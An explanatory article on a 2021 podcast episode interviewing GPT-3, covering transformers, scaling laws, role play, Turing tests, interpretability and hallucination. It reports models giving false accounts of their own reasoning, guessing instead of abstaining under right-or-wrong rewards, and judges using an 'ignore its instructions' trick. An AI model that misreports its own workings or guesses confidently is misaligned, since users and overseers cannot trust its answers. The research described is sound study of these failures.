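# "An interview with an A.I.": the 2021 Clearer Thinking episode with GPT-3 and Jeremy Nixon

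## The episode and its explanation of GPT-3

*An interview with an A.I. (with GPT-3 and Jeremy Nixon)* (2021) is the 73rd episode of Clearer Thinking, a podcast hosted by Spencer Greenberg. It runs for 1 hour and 53 minutes. Podcast feeds date it 30 September 2021, but its own page dates it 1 October. The A.I. is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020. A language model is a program trained to predict which piece of text comes next. The human guest, Jeremy Nixon, joins to explain how GPT-3 works and why it matters.

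The episode has five segments. It opens with a conversation between Greenberg and GPT-3, whose lines the producer, Josh Castle, reads aloud. Greenberg's conversation with Nixon takes up the middle of the episode. A second conversation with GPT-3 follows, and partway through, the model starts generating Greenberg's lines as well as its own. In the fourth segment, a blogger called LSUser talks to a GPT-3 simulation of Elon Musk, and the fifth is a dialogue between a simulated Donald Trump and a simulated Kanye West.

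Nixon had been a guest on Clearer Thinking once before, in the May 2021 episode *Knowledge Management and Deugenesis (with Jeremy Nixon)*, where he talked mostly about how he organises what he learns. By then he had founded Consilience, an information retrieval company. Before that he had done machine learning research at Google Brain, one of the Google groups behind the network design that GPT-3 uses, and studied applied mathematics at Harvard. His explanation of GPT-3 is mostly sound, but he gives it aloud, without a whiteboard, and it is imprecise in several places that matter.

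### From linear regression to next-token prediction

Greenberg starts with linear regression. To predict a person's weight from height and age, a regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results. Greenberg describes a neural network as repeated rounds of regressions, where the outputs of each round go through a nonlinear step and become the inputs of the next. The coefficients are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

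Without the nonlinear step, stacking layers achieves nothing. If the first layer computes h = 2x + 1 and the second computes y = 3h − 4, the result is y = 6x − 1, another straight line. A hundred such layers would also reduce to a single straight line. Replacing h with max(0, h), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, puts a bend in the line. The sum of max(0, x) and max(0, −x) is the absolute value of x, a V shape that no linear regression on x can produce. More units give more bends, and with enough of them a network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. Nixon cites this theorem, which guarantees that suitable parameters exist but not that training will find them. He rightly adds that using many layers makes the search easier in practice.

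Nixon also describes a network as a regression that looks for interactions between its inputs, such as height times age. That is a fair description of the result but less so of the mechanism, because an ordinary layer never multiplies two inputs together. The layer's nonlinear step produces the effect of an interaction.

GPT-3 uses all this to compute a probability for every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that might come next. Training scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which Nixon mentions in passing. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "mat", the loss is 0 if the model gave "mat" a probability of 1, 0.69 at 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1 and 4.61 at 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a high loss.

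Over a longer text, the losses on the individual tokens are averaged. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and their mean is 1.07. Raising e to that power gives about 2.9, which researchers call the perplexity. It means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between roughly three equally likely tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that the model had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The best earlier result from a model not trained on that collection was 35.8.

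Training computes the loss on a batch of text, adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer. This is self-supervised learning, and Nixon treats it as the point of the approach, since people had already written the training data on the internet for other reasons. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from pages that people had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia.

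### The transformer

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent neural networks, including the widely used long short-term memory network (LSTM). A recurrent network processes a text in order, carrying a running summary from each token to the next, so it cannot start on the tenth token until it has finished the ninth. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues replaced this design with the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

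Nixon is wrong to call transformers the first sequence-to-sequence models to work in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues name earlier ones, ByteNet and ConvS2S, which used convolution to process all positions at once. They claimed only that the transformer was, as far as they knew, the first such model to rely entirely on attention.

Attention is the operation by which a transformer weighs other tokens when it computes its representation of one token. Each token arrives as a vector, a list of numbers. Multiplying that vector by three matrices of parameters gives three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the new representation of the first:

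Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by √dₖ keeps these dot products, or scores, from growing too large when the vectors are long. For each query, softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

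Take the text "The cat slept", count each word as one token, and let dₖ be 4. With invented numbers, the calculation for "slept" goes like this:

| Token | Dot product of its key with the query of "slept" | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| cat | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| slept | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |

The new vector for "slept" is 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2), or (2.75, 0.58). Most of it comes from "cat", as it should if the model is to identify who slept.

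The same calculation applies to the other two tokens, but in GPT-3 each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. "Cat" can draw on "The" and "cat". If their scores are equal, each gets a weight of one half and the result is (2.5, 0.5). "The" can draw only on itself, so its result stays (1, 1). The network enforces the restriction by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Without it, training would be pointless because the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

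Nixon gets two points wrong. He says that attention heads look at the entire sentence simultaneously, which is true of BERT, the Google model he also mentions, but not of GPT-3. He also says that they average the sentence into a vector whose size does not depend on the sentence's length. Each vector does have a fixed size, but there is one per token, so the three tokens in the example produced three vectors. GPT-3 needs all of them because it makes a prediction at every position.

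A full transformer does this many times. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called "heads", in parallel, then passes every token's vector through a small network of the kind Greenberg described, with a linear step, a nonlinear step and another linear step. The layer also adds each stage's input back to its output, a shortcut that Nixon mentions for other networks. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook, these shortcuts keep the training signal from fading, as special gates do in recurrent networks. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and represents every token by 12,288 numbers. Since attention alone ignores word order, the model also needs information about position, which Vaswani and colleagues added to the vectors at the start.

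The gain in speed comes during training, when the whole text is already available and the model can compute its predictions at all positions of a passage at once, up to 2,048 tokens in GPT-3's case. A recurrent layer needs as many successive steps as there are tokens, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. To generate text, the model has to add each new token to the text and run again, because the next prediction depends on it. Nixon's contrast between parallel transformers and sequential older networks is therefore right about how GPT-3 was trained, but GPT-3 still produced its replies in the episode one token at a time.

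### How much of the gain is scale

Greenberg then asks whether the older networks would have equalled transformers if they had just been given more computation. Nixon thinks that "the vast majority of the benefit is from scalability". Graphics processors do many calculations at once, which suits transformers, so a laboratory can train a much larger transformer than recurrent network on the same hardware in the same time. He connects this with computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that the methods that win in the long run are those that make good use of growing computation.

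This answer claims that transformers get more calculations done per hour but have little further advantage, so an older network given the same number of calculations would do about as well. Later work suggests the second claim is wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares LSTMs and transformers trained at several sizes by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which excludes the speed of the hardware. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as many to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the gap between an LSTM and an early-style transformer is about 350-fold.

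That last figure is uncertain, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, and small errors in the slope grow large over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues also left out newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier given a statistical estimate of only about 7 times for the transformer's advantage, though it noted that this could understate the value of how conveniently the design puts computation to use. Still, the direction seems clear enough. Nixon was right that the transformer's advantage shows at scale, but part of that advantage lies in the design and would remain on hardware that did one calculation at a time. We can't tell from these experiments how large that part is compared with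 the gain in speed, because they didn't measure speed.

Nixon's account of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is better supported. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design, except that they restricted some layers' attention to nearby tokens. They also enlarged the training text, from 40 gigabytes to 570 according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers.

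OpenAI had reason to expect that this would work. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues had shown that the loss falls along a power law as the model, the training data or the computation grows. The trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each doubling of a resource reduces the loss by the same percentage. Nixon calls the improvements logarithmic, which is a good approximation only over a short range.

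Recurrent networks had shown such regularity earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), two different recurrent designs had almost the same exponent for the amount of training text, about −0.066. With that exponent, doubling the text cuts the loss by between 4 and 5%, and ten times the text cuts it by about 14%. These gains are small but dependable, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a very large training run. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the loss kept falling with computation along the same trend for another two orders of magnitude, with only small deviations.

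One part of Kaplan's analysis did not last. It advised spending most of any extra computation on a larger model and comparatively little on more text, and GPT-3 followed the advice: 300 billion tokens for 175 billion parameters is fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised the rule. They modelled the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, the second term is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of too little training. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) sets out, the problem is then to minimise this sum for a given amount of computation, which is roughly 6 × N × D operations. For GPT-3 that makes about 3 × 10²³. Hoffmann's answer was that parameters and tokens should grow in step, so four times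 the computation should buy a model twice as large and twice as much text.

By that rule, GPT-3 was too big for its training data. Gundlach and colleagues trace the error in Kaplan's figures to the small size of the models in the original experiments, parameters left out of the count, and a detail of the training schedule. They estimate that the correction was equivalent to less than a tenfold increase in computation across most of the range in use. The basic finding therefore still holds, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as a power law in computation, data and model size. But the correction does count against how Nixon talks about progress in the episode. He nearly always measures it by the number of parameters, and the next step he describes is a model with trillions of them.

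### Learning from examples in the prompt

Nixon is most impressed by few-shot learning, which means getting a model to do a task by putting a few examples in the prompt, the text it is given to continue. Translation is the standard example. If the prompt lists "bread → pain" and "water → eau" and ends with "cheese →", the most likely continuation is "fromage". The model's parameters don't change. It still predicts what comes next, and the examples make a French word most likely. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, required further training on thousands of labelled examples for every new task.

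Nixon speaks of one to five examples, but Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. The examples helped more on some tests than on others. With many examples instead of none, GPT-3's score rose from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions, another question set. Nixon goes too far when he says that learning from examples in this way solves the problem of transferring knowledge between domains, at least within language. Even with many examples, GPT-3 sometimes matched specially trained models but more often fell short of them, and it struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

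Greenberg suggests, and Nixon agrees, that the examples in a prompt steer the model to the part of the network that has already learned the task. Real text contains translations, poems and questions with answers, so a model that predicts text well must have learned something about each, and the prompt only indicates which one is wanted.

Translation fits this reading well. GPT-2 learned to translate a little from 10 megabytes of French left in its training data after an attempt to filter out everything but English, and the two French words in the prompt above can hardly teach a model the French word for cheese. The LAMBADA test also fits. It asks for the last word of a passage, but the passage gives a language model no sign that it should stop after one word. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. If the examples taught English, one should help a little,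 but it lowered the score. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

Greenberg's reading fits other tasks less easily. Brown and colleagues also had GPT-3 use invented words in a sentence after a single definition. The network can't have stored the meaning of a word that did not exist before the test, so the model must take it from the prompt. The general skill of using a word as somebody has just defined it may still have been there already, in which case a weaker form of Greenberg's reading holds. Brown and colleagues leave the matter open, explaining in a footnote that their terms are meant to cover both learning a new task on the spot and recognising one from training. Greenberg's reading is the more natural one for most of what GPT-3 does in the episode, where the prompt describes a wise machine on a podcast and the model continues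 the text to match.

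## The conversations with GPT-3 and what they show

Greenberg reads his prompt aloud at the start of the Clearer Thinking episode. In it, he describes a podcast host interviewing an artificial intelligence, calls the guest "amazingly intelligent" and promises insightful answers. The prompt ends with Greenberg's first line, a label announcing the "extremely advanced" GPT-3 as the next speaker, and a colon. The model generated what was likely to follow the colon, Greenberg added his next line, and the conversation so far became the new prompt. He openly says he was steering the model to act as if it were in a conversation and to come up with smart things.

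### Choosing among replies

Greenberg knew that GPT-3 samples could mislead because people seldom say how many attempts they discarded, so he allowed himself up to two replies to each of his lines and kept the better one. He usually took the first but quite often needed the second, and once or twice he may have generated a third by mistake. Castle later describes the limit as two additional replies, which would make three in all. Greenberg also redid one section with a different prompt because it hadn't worked, and he held the conversation in several long pieces that he joined afterwards.

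Even a second try makes a large difference. Suppose that 60% of GPT-3's replies are acceptable and that the tries are independent. Two tries both fail with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the better of the two is acceptable 84% of the time. Over a whole conversation the effect compounds:

| Replies to choose from | Chance that at least one is acceptable | Chance of 20 acceptable lines in a row |
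|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 84% | 3% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 27% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 92% |

The last row roughly matches the simulated Elon Musk dialogue. According to Castle, the blogger generated an average of about five extra outputs per reply. The 60% is invented, but with any similar figure, the Musk dialogue would be much more coherent than Greenberg's even if the model were no better.

The blogger, who spells the name lsusr, has described the method in comments on a similar dialogue, *I wanted to interview Eliezer Yudkowsky but he's busy*. In that dialogue, GPT-3 plays Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. Lsusr rarely needed more than ten tries to get a reply, and thought that changing the prompt mattered more than discarding answers. But lsusr also kept the good half of some replies and let the model continue from there, cut others short, and removed an interruption by the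 economist Robin Hanson that the model had added unprompted. One reader felt misled because GPT-3 normally lost coherence over a long text and the editing had hidden this.

### What GPT-3 came out with

Early in the interview, Greenberg remarks that GPT-3 can produce intelligent-sounding lines if given the right prompts. GPT-3 replies, "I am intelligent," and maintains this through several challenges. Much later, it proposes a debate on whether human-level AI already exists. Greenberg opens by pointing out that GPT-3 is clearly not as smart as a human. GPT-3 immediately agrees and lists its defects, including a lack of consciousness and an inability to think in symbols. When Greenberg asks why it still thinks human-level AI exists, it answers that the human brain is an example.

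GPT-3 also repeats itself. When asked whether people should fear AI, it first answers that it doesn't know, then that it thinks they shouldn't, and then gives the second answer again in slightly different words. Greenberg responds by raising the presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This makes new words more likely. The transcript gives the new value as 0.06. If that is right, the change multiplied the odds of a used token against an unused one by e^(−0.06), or 0.94, which is a very small effect. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, the factor would have been 0.14. GPT-3 soon enters a second loop, answering that the meaning of life is related to the meaning of death and vice versa. The loop ends when Greenberg loses patience and GPT-3 offers 42, the joke answer from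 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

GPT-3's most impressive-looking answer contains two errors. It gives the brain 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and correctly multiplies these to get 100 trillion synapses. It then adds another 100 trillion connections between neurons and arrives at about a quadrillion. Synapses are the connections between neurons, so this counts them twice. The addition is also wrong, because the two figures add up to 200 trillion, a fifth of the total GPT-3 gives.

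GPT-3 is just as fluent but makes worse mistakes when Greenberg asks it to impersonate Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian philosopher. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences for everyone's wellbeing, yet the simulated Singer says there are also reasons that don't depend on consequences. When Greenberg points out the conflict, the reply affirms utilitarianism and then repeats the conflicting claim.

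Greenberg next asks about the repugnant conclusion, a problem Derek Parfit raised in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If the best world is the one with the most total wellbeing, then for any population of very happy people there is a better, much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of 2 trillion, so their world counts as better. In GPT-3's version, the larger population has about the same average happiness as ours, which removes what makes the conclusion repugnant. The answer then digresses into hunger and birth rates. Asked for a solution, GPT-3 rejects its own version of the premise and, a few sentences later, writes that there are good reasons to accept the conclusion.

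The simulated Musk starts with an argument about video games, from Pong to photorealistic worlds, that very closely follows what the real Musk said at a 2016 conference. The rest is harder to trace to a source. Lsusr tells the character that he is a simulation and changes the colour of his sky to prove it. The character protests that he has a mind and feelings, and eventually leaves the chat.

Castle recognised that the Singer and Musk segments might only repeat the two men's talking points. He chose Donald Trump and Kanye West for the last segment because their personalities are so recognisable, and the producers rejected first attempts only if they were repetitive, nonsensical or too boring. The test is imperfect because people recognise a personality partly by its phrases. Both characters claim to have "dragon energy", for example, which comes from a tweet West wrote in 2018. An exchange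 in which West tells Trump that his great flaw is wanting to be liked, and Trump answers twice that he is the most powerful man in the world, is better evidence that GPT-3 did more than repeat talking points. The exchange is a joke about a character, and it doesn't come from either man's talking points.

### Likely text, intelligence and role play

Greenberg thinks GPT-3 only produces text that is likely to come next. If so, its statement that it is intelligent is not evidence that it is, because a model continuing his prompt would produce that statement whether or not it was true. This seems right, and it applies equally to GPT-3's later statement that it is not conscious.

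Finding the likely text may still involve intelligence. After "348 + 275 =" the likely text is the correct answer, and a model can give it reliably only by memorising the sum or working it out. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right when the prompt contained examples. They found only 17 of 2,000 such problems in the training data. GPT-3's wrong answers often looked like a failure to carry a 1, and the researchers took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. But it got only 9 to 10% of five-digit sums right, so its method was not general.

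Philosophers had debated this in July 2020, shortly after GPT-3 appeared, in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. David Chalmers calls the model's training mindless, since it only analyses the statistics of language, but thinks that doing this really well requires some of the capacities of general intelligence. He is inclined to credit GPT-3 with a weak form of intelligence, at least judging by its behaviour.

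This behavioural standard comes up in the episode when GPT-3 compares defining intelligence to defining a chair as something to sit on. Greenberg asks whether it means that whatever behaves intelligently is intelligent, just as whatever works as a chair is a chair. That is a serious position, but Greenberg is the one who turns the analogy into an argument. GPT-3 responds only by repeating that it is intelligent.

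Shannon Vallor makes the best case against the behavioural standard, or at least against applying it to isolated answers. She argues that understanding is the ongoing labour of connecting each new claim to earlier ones and to a shared world, so a clever paragraph is no evidence of it. Her example is a GPT-3 essay on whether AI can be conscious, which reversed its position every few sentences. The Singer dialogue has the same fault. Vallor also predicts that a more powerful version would fail in the same way. That is harder to support from such examples, because consistency comes in degrees and a better model could be more consistent.

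Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, explains the inconsistency differently. GPT-3 learned from text by many people, so it has no stable identity. It continues as whichever character the prompt introduces, whether that is Sarah, who likes science, or Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Chalmers likewise compares GPT-3 to a chameleon.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop this into a general account. On their view, the model plays whatever character fits the text so far, drawing on the novels, interviews and film scripts in its training data. It keeps a range of possible characters open, which narrows as the conversation goes on, rather than settling on one in advance. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to choose an object at the start. At the end it names something that fits all its answers. If the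 user regenerates the final reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have chosen the first one at the start.

Shanahan and colleagues expect a model that is making things up to give very different answers if it is asked the same question repeatedly. If it is playing an honest character and has absorbed wrong information, its answers should stay much the same. Greenberg generated two replies to many of his questions, so he had the data for this test, but the episode includes only the replies he kept. Lsusr did post five unselected replies to the same opening line. In one, the simulated Yudkowsky accepts that he is a simulation, while in another he isn't sure whether he is the real one.

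Role play explains GPT-3's behaviour in the interview better than the alternatives do. The confident machine and the modest one are both familiar characters, and GPT-3 plays whichever fits Greenberg's lines. Greenberg comes close to this view when he tells GPT-3 that a person who contradicted himself so much would be a liar, but that it is unfair to call a text predictor one. However, Shanahan and colleagues apply the account mainly to models without further training by reinforcement learning, and say it is unclear whether it holds for others. It also leaves open how well a model can play a part, since playing someone who can add requires getting the sums right.

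### Passing for human

People can know how the model works and still respond to it as a person. Henry Shevlin, another of the philosophers, had GPT-3 simulate the late novelist Terry Pratchett, and the character became frightened and asked for help. Shevlin was sure nobody was there but still felt some obligation to comfort him.

At some point in the second conversation, GPT-3 takes over Greenberg's lines, and only a sound effect signals the change. Castle explains this afterwards and invites listeners to get in touch about whether they could tell. The episode gives no results, and the transcript doesn't mark where the switch happens. It may be where Greenberg has two speeches in a row, shortly after he jokes about swapping roles with the AI. The host still asks for evidence after that point, but he soon praises GPT-3 as thoughtful and self-aware, which is out of character because Greenberg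 had earlier told it that it was becoming a bad guest.

Brown and colleagues had already run a controlled test of this kind. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. A program selected the output, so nobody could pick the best articles. About 80 Americans then judged whether each article they read was by a person or a machine. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another group, who saw deliberately bad articles from a small model, were right 86% of the time, so inattention doesn't explain the result. With articles of about 500 words, judges were again right 52% of the time. Training helps only a little. According to *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), trained judges in an earlier experiment were right about 55% of the time on text by GPT-3.

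Passing as human proved much harder for the models in conversation, where people could ask questions, than in articles. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) had people chat online with a partner and decide whether it was human. GPT-3.5, a successor to the model in the episode, passed in 20% of games, while ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%. GPT-4 passed in 49.7%, and real people in 66%.

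Alan Turing's original test is stricter, because the judge questions a person and a machine side by side and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. Each judge had five minutes to message both partners. Over 1,023 games, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same prompt. GPT-4.5 got 36% when its prompt told it only to convince the judge that it was human. ELIZA got 23%, which shows that judges weren't simply guessing.

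These results are strong evidence that a language model can pass for a person in a short chat, but much weaker evidence of intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they mostly cited style and the flow of conversation as reasons for their verdicts. They did best when they wrote something bizarre or used a standard trick such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. GPT-4.5's success rate also doubled when the prompt gave it a better role to play, with no change to the network, which fits the role-play account.

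### The model's accounts of itself

One exchange in the episode raises the question of whether GPT-3 can accurately describe how it produces its answers, which conversation alone can't settle. GPT-3 defines intelligence as the ability to learn from experience and choose behaviour that serves one's goals. Greenberg can't find the wording on Google and asks how the model came up with it. GPT-3 replies that it first asked itself what it means to have a goal, then what it means to learn, and finally what it means to choose behaviour that serves a goal, but Greenberg doesn't believe this account.

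He has good reason, because no such questions appear in the text and the model had nowhere else to write them down. A thoughtful person might tell the same story if asked the same thing, so the model was likely to produce it whatever the network really did. But Greenberg's own account, that the model was predicting what would come next, doesn't explain how it arrived at this definition. Finding that out would require examining the network's internal computations.

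In 2021 that was barely possible. Nixon explained that the early layers of image networks learn to detect edges and simple curves, much as the first stage of the brain's visual cortex does. Researchers can see this by displaying what each unit responds to. He knew of nothing as clear in text models. He hoped a model might one day turn its internal representations into a written explanation of why it made a prediction.

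Researchers have since found much more readable structure. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used a second network to break down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of components called features. Many corresponded to recognisable things. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set this feature to a very high value and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. This goes further than the edge detectors Nixon had in mind because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes, including about itself.

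In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used related tools to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It presumably gave this wrong explanation because people explain addition that way in the training data. GPT-3's story about its definition looks like the same kind of mistake. The result also casts some doubt on Brown and colleagues' interpretation of the missed carries, since a network that never carries could make the same errors if its estimate of the size were slightly wrong.

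So Nixon's written explanations can't simply come from asking the model. A model's reports about itself may still have some basis, though. When a transformer generates a new token, it can attend to the results of its calculations on earlier ones, so information about its own processing is available in principle. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether models use this information. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The prompt didn't mention the concept, so the model could name it reliably only by drawing on its internal state. Claude Opus 4.1 named it about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it rarely reported a concept when Lindsey had inserted none. That is more often than Greenberg's argument would suggest,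 but such reports are too unreliable to replace examining the model's internals.

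## Truthfulness and the risks of generated text

GPT-3 also makes false statements about things other than itself. In the episode, Greenberg points out that a model trained on much of the web, many books and Wikipedia can't distinguish the true parts from the false ones. Someone who asks GPT-3 a question can't tell whether the answer reflects the scientific consensus or what some strangers once wrote online.

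Nixon suggested several remedies. Developers could separate text that is probably true, such as scientific papers, from text that may not be, such as Reddit posts, and teach the model the difference. They could also build a large benchmark of truthfulness. If a model's confidence were calibrated, so that it was right about 70% of the time when it was 70% confident, the system could warn users about doubtful answers. Search engines could give extractive answers, which are copied from an identifiable page, so that readers can judge the source's reputation, much as people take a hard question to a friend who knows the subject. Nixon expected truthful generation to be a major research focus for about five years, a period that has just ended.

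He also says that concern for correct answers was one of the main reasons OpenAI built GPT-3 and Google did not, but he gives no source for this explanation.

### Misconceptions and guesses

A benchmark of the kind Nixon wanted, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), appeared in September 2021, at about the same time as the episode. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most other tests. One would expect this from Greenberg's description of the problem, because a model that is better at imitating the web is also better at imitating its mistakes. Lin and colleagues concluded that training models further with a goal other than imitation was more promising than making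 them bigger.

Sorting reliable text from unreliable text should help with misconceptions, but it can't remove all errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen a particular one can't work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the argument implies that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

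The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones, and use the model to sort them by calling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of true statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the cutoff and the share of the training text they really make up. It is a measure of poor calibration, and the first stage of training usually makes it small. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model sorts 20% of the statements wrongly and δ is close to zero, at least 39.7% of the birthdays it generates will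 be wrong.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model truthful. If a calibrated model gives answers to which it assigns a 30% probability of being correct, about 70% of them will be wrong. To avoid those errors, the model has to give no answer or indicate the uncertainty.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and abstaining is better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining.

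They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model then gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). A model that is exactly 75% sure breaks even, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

This explains the guessing only if the scoring affects how models learn. Experiments with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well, suggest that it does. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards made models more accurate but stopped them from abstaining at all, so they gave many false answers. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one often led models to abstain on every question. A model that gets 30% of its answers right early in training averages −0.4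 by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it may learn to always abstain before its answers improve.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could cut wrong answers significantly without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. So Kalai and colleagues appear to be right about the incentive, but choosing the penalty is harder than it looks from their formula.

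### How often current models are wrong

The AI testing company Artificial Analysis has a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), that penalises wrong answers. It contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web, under instructions that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

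The table gives results for four models. Some of the percentages are calculated from scores in the paper, an April 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and the October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Date of results | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
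| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so the improvement over the year is probably larger than the table shows. Much of that improvement comes from models answering more questions correctly. This is the only reason GPT-5.5 was wrong less often than GPT-5. On the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer slightly more often than GPT-5 did. Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but is wrong less than a quarter as often.

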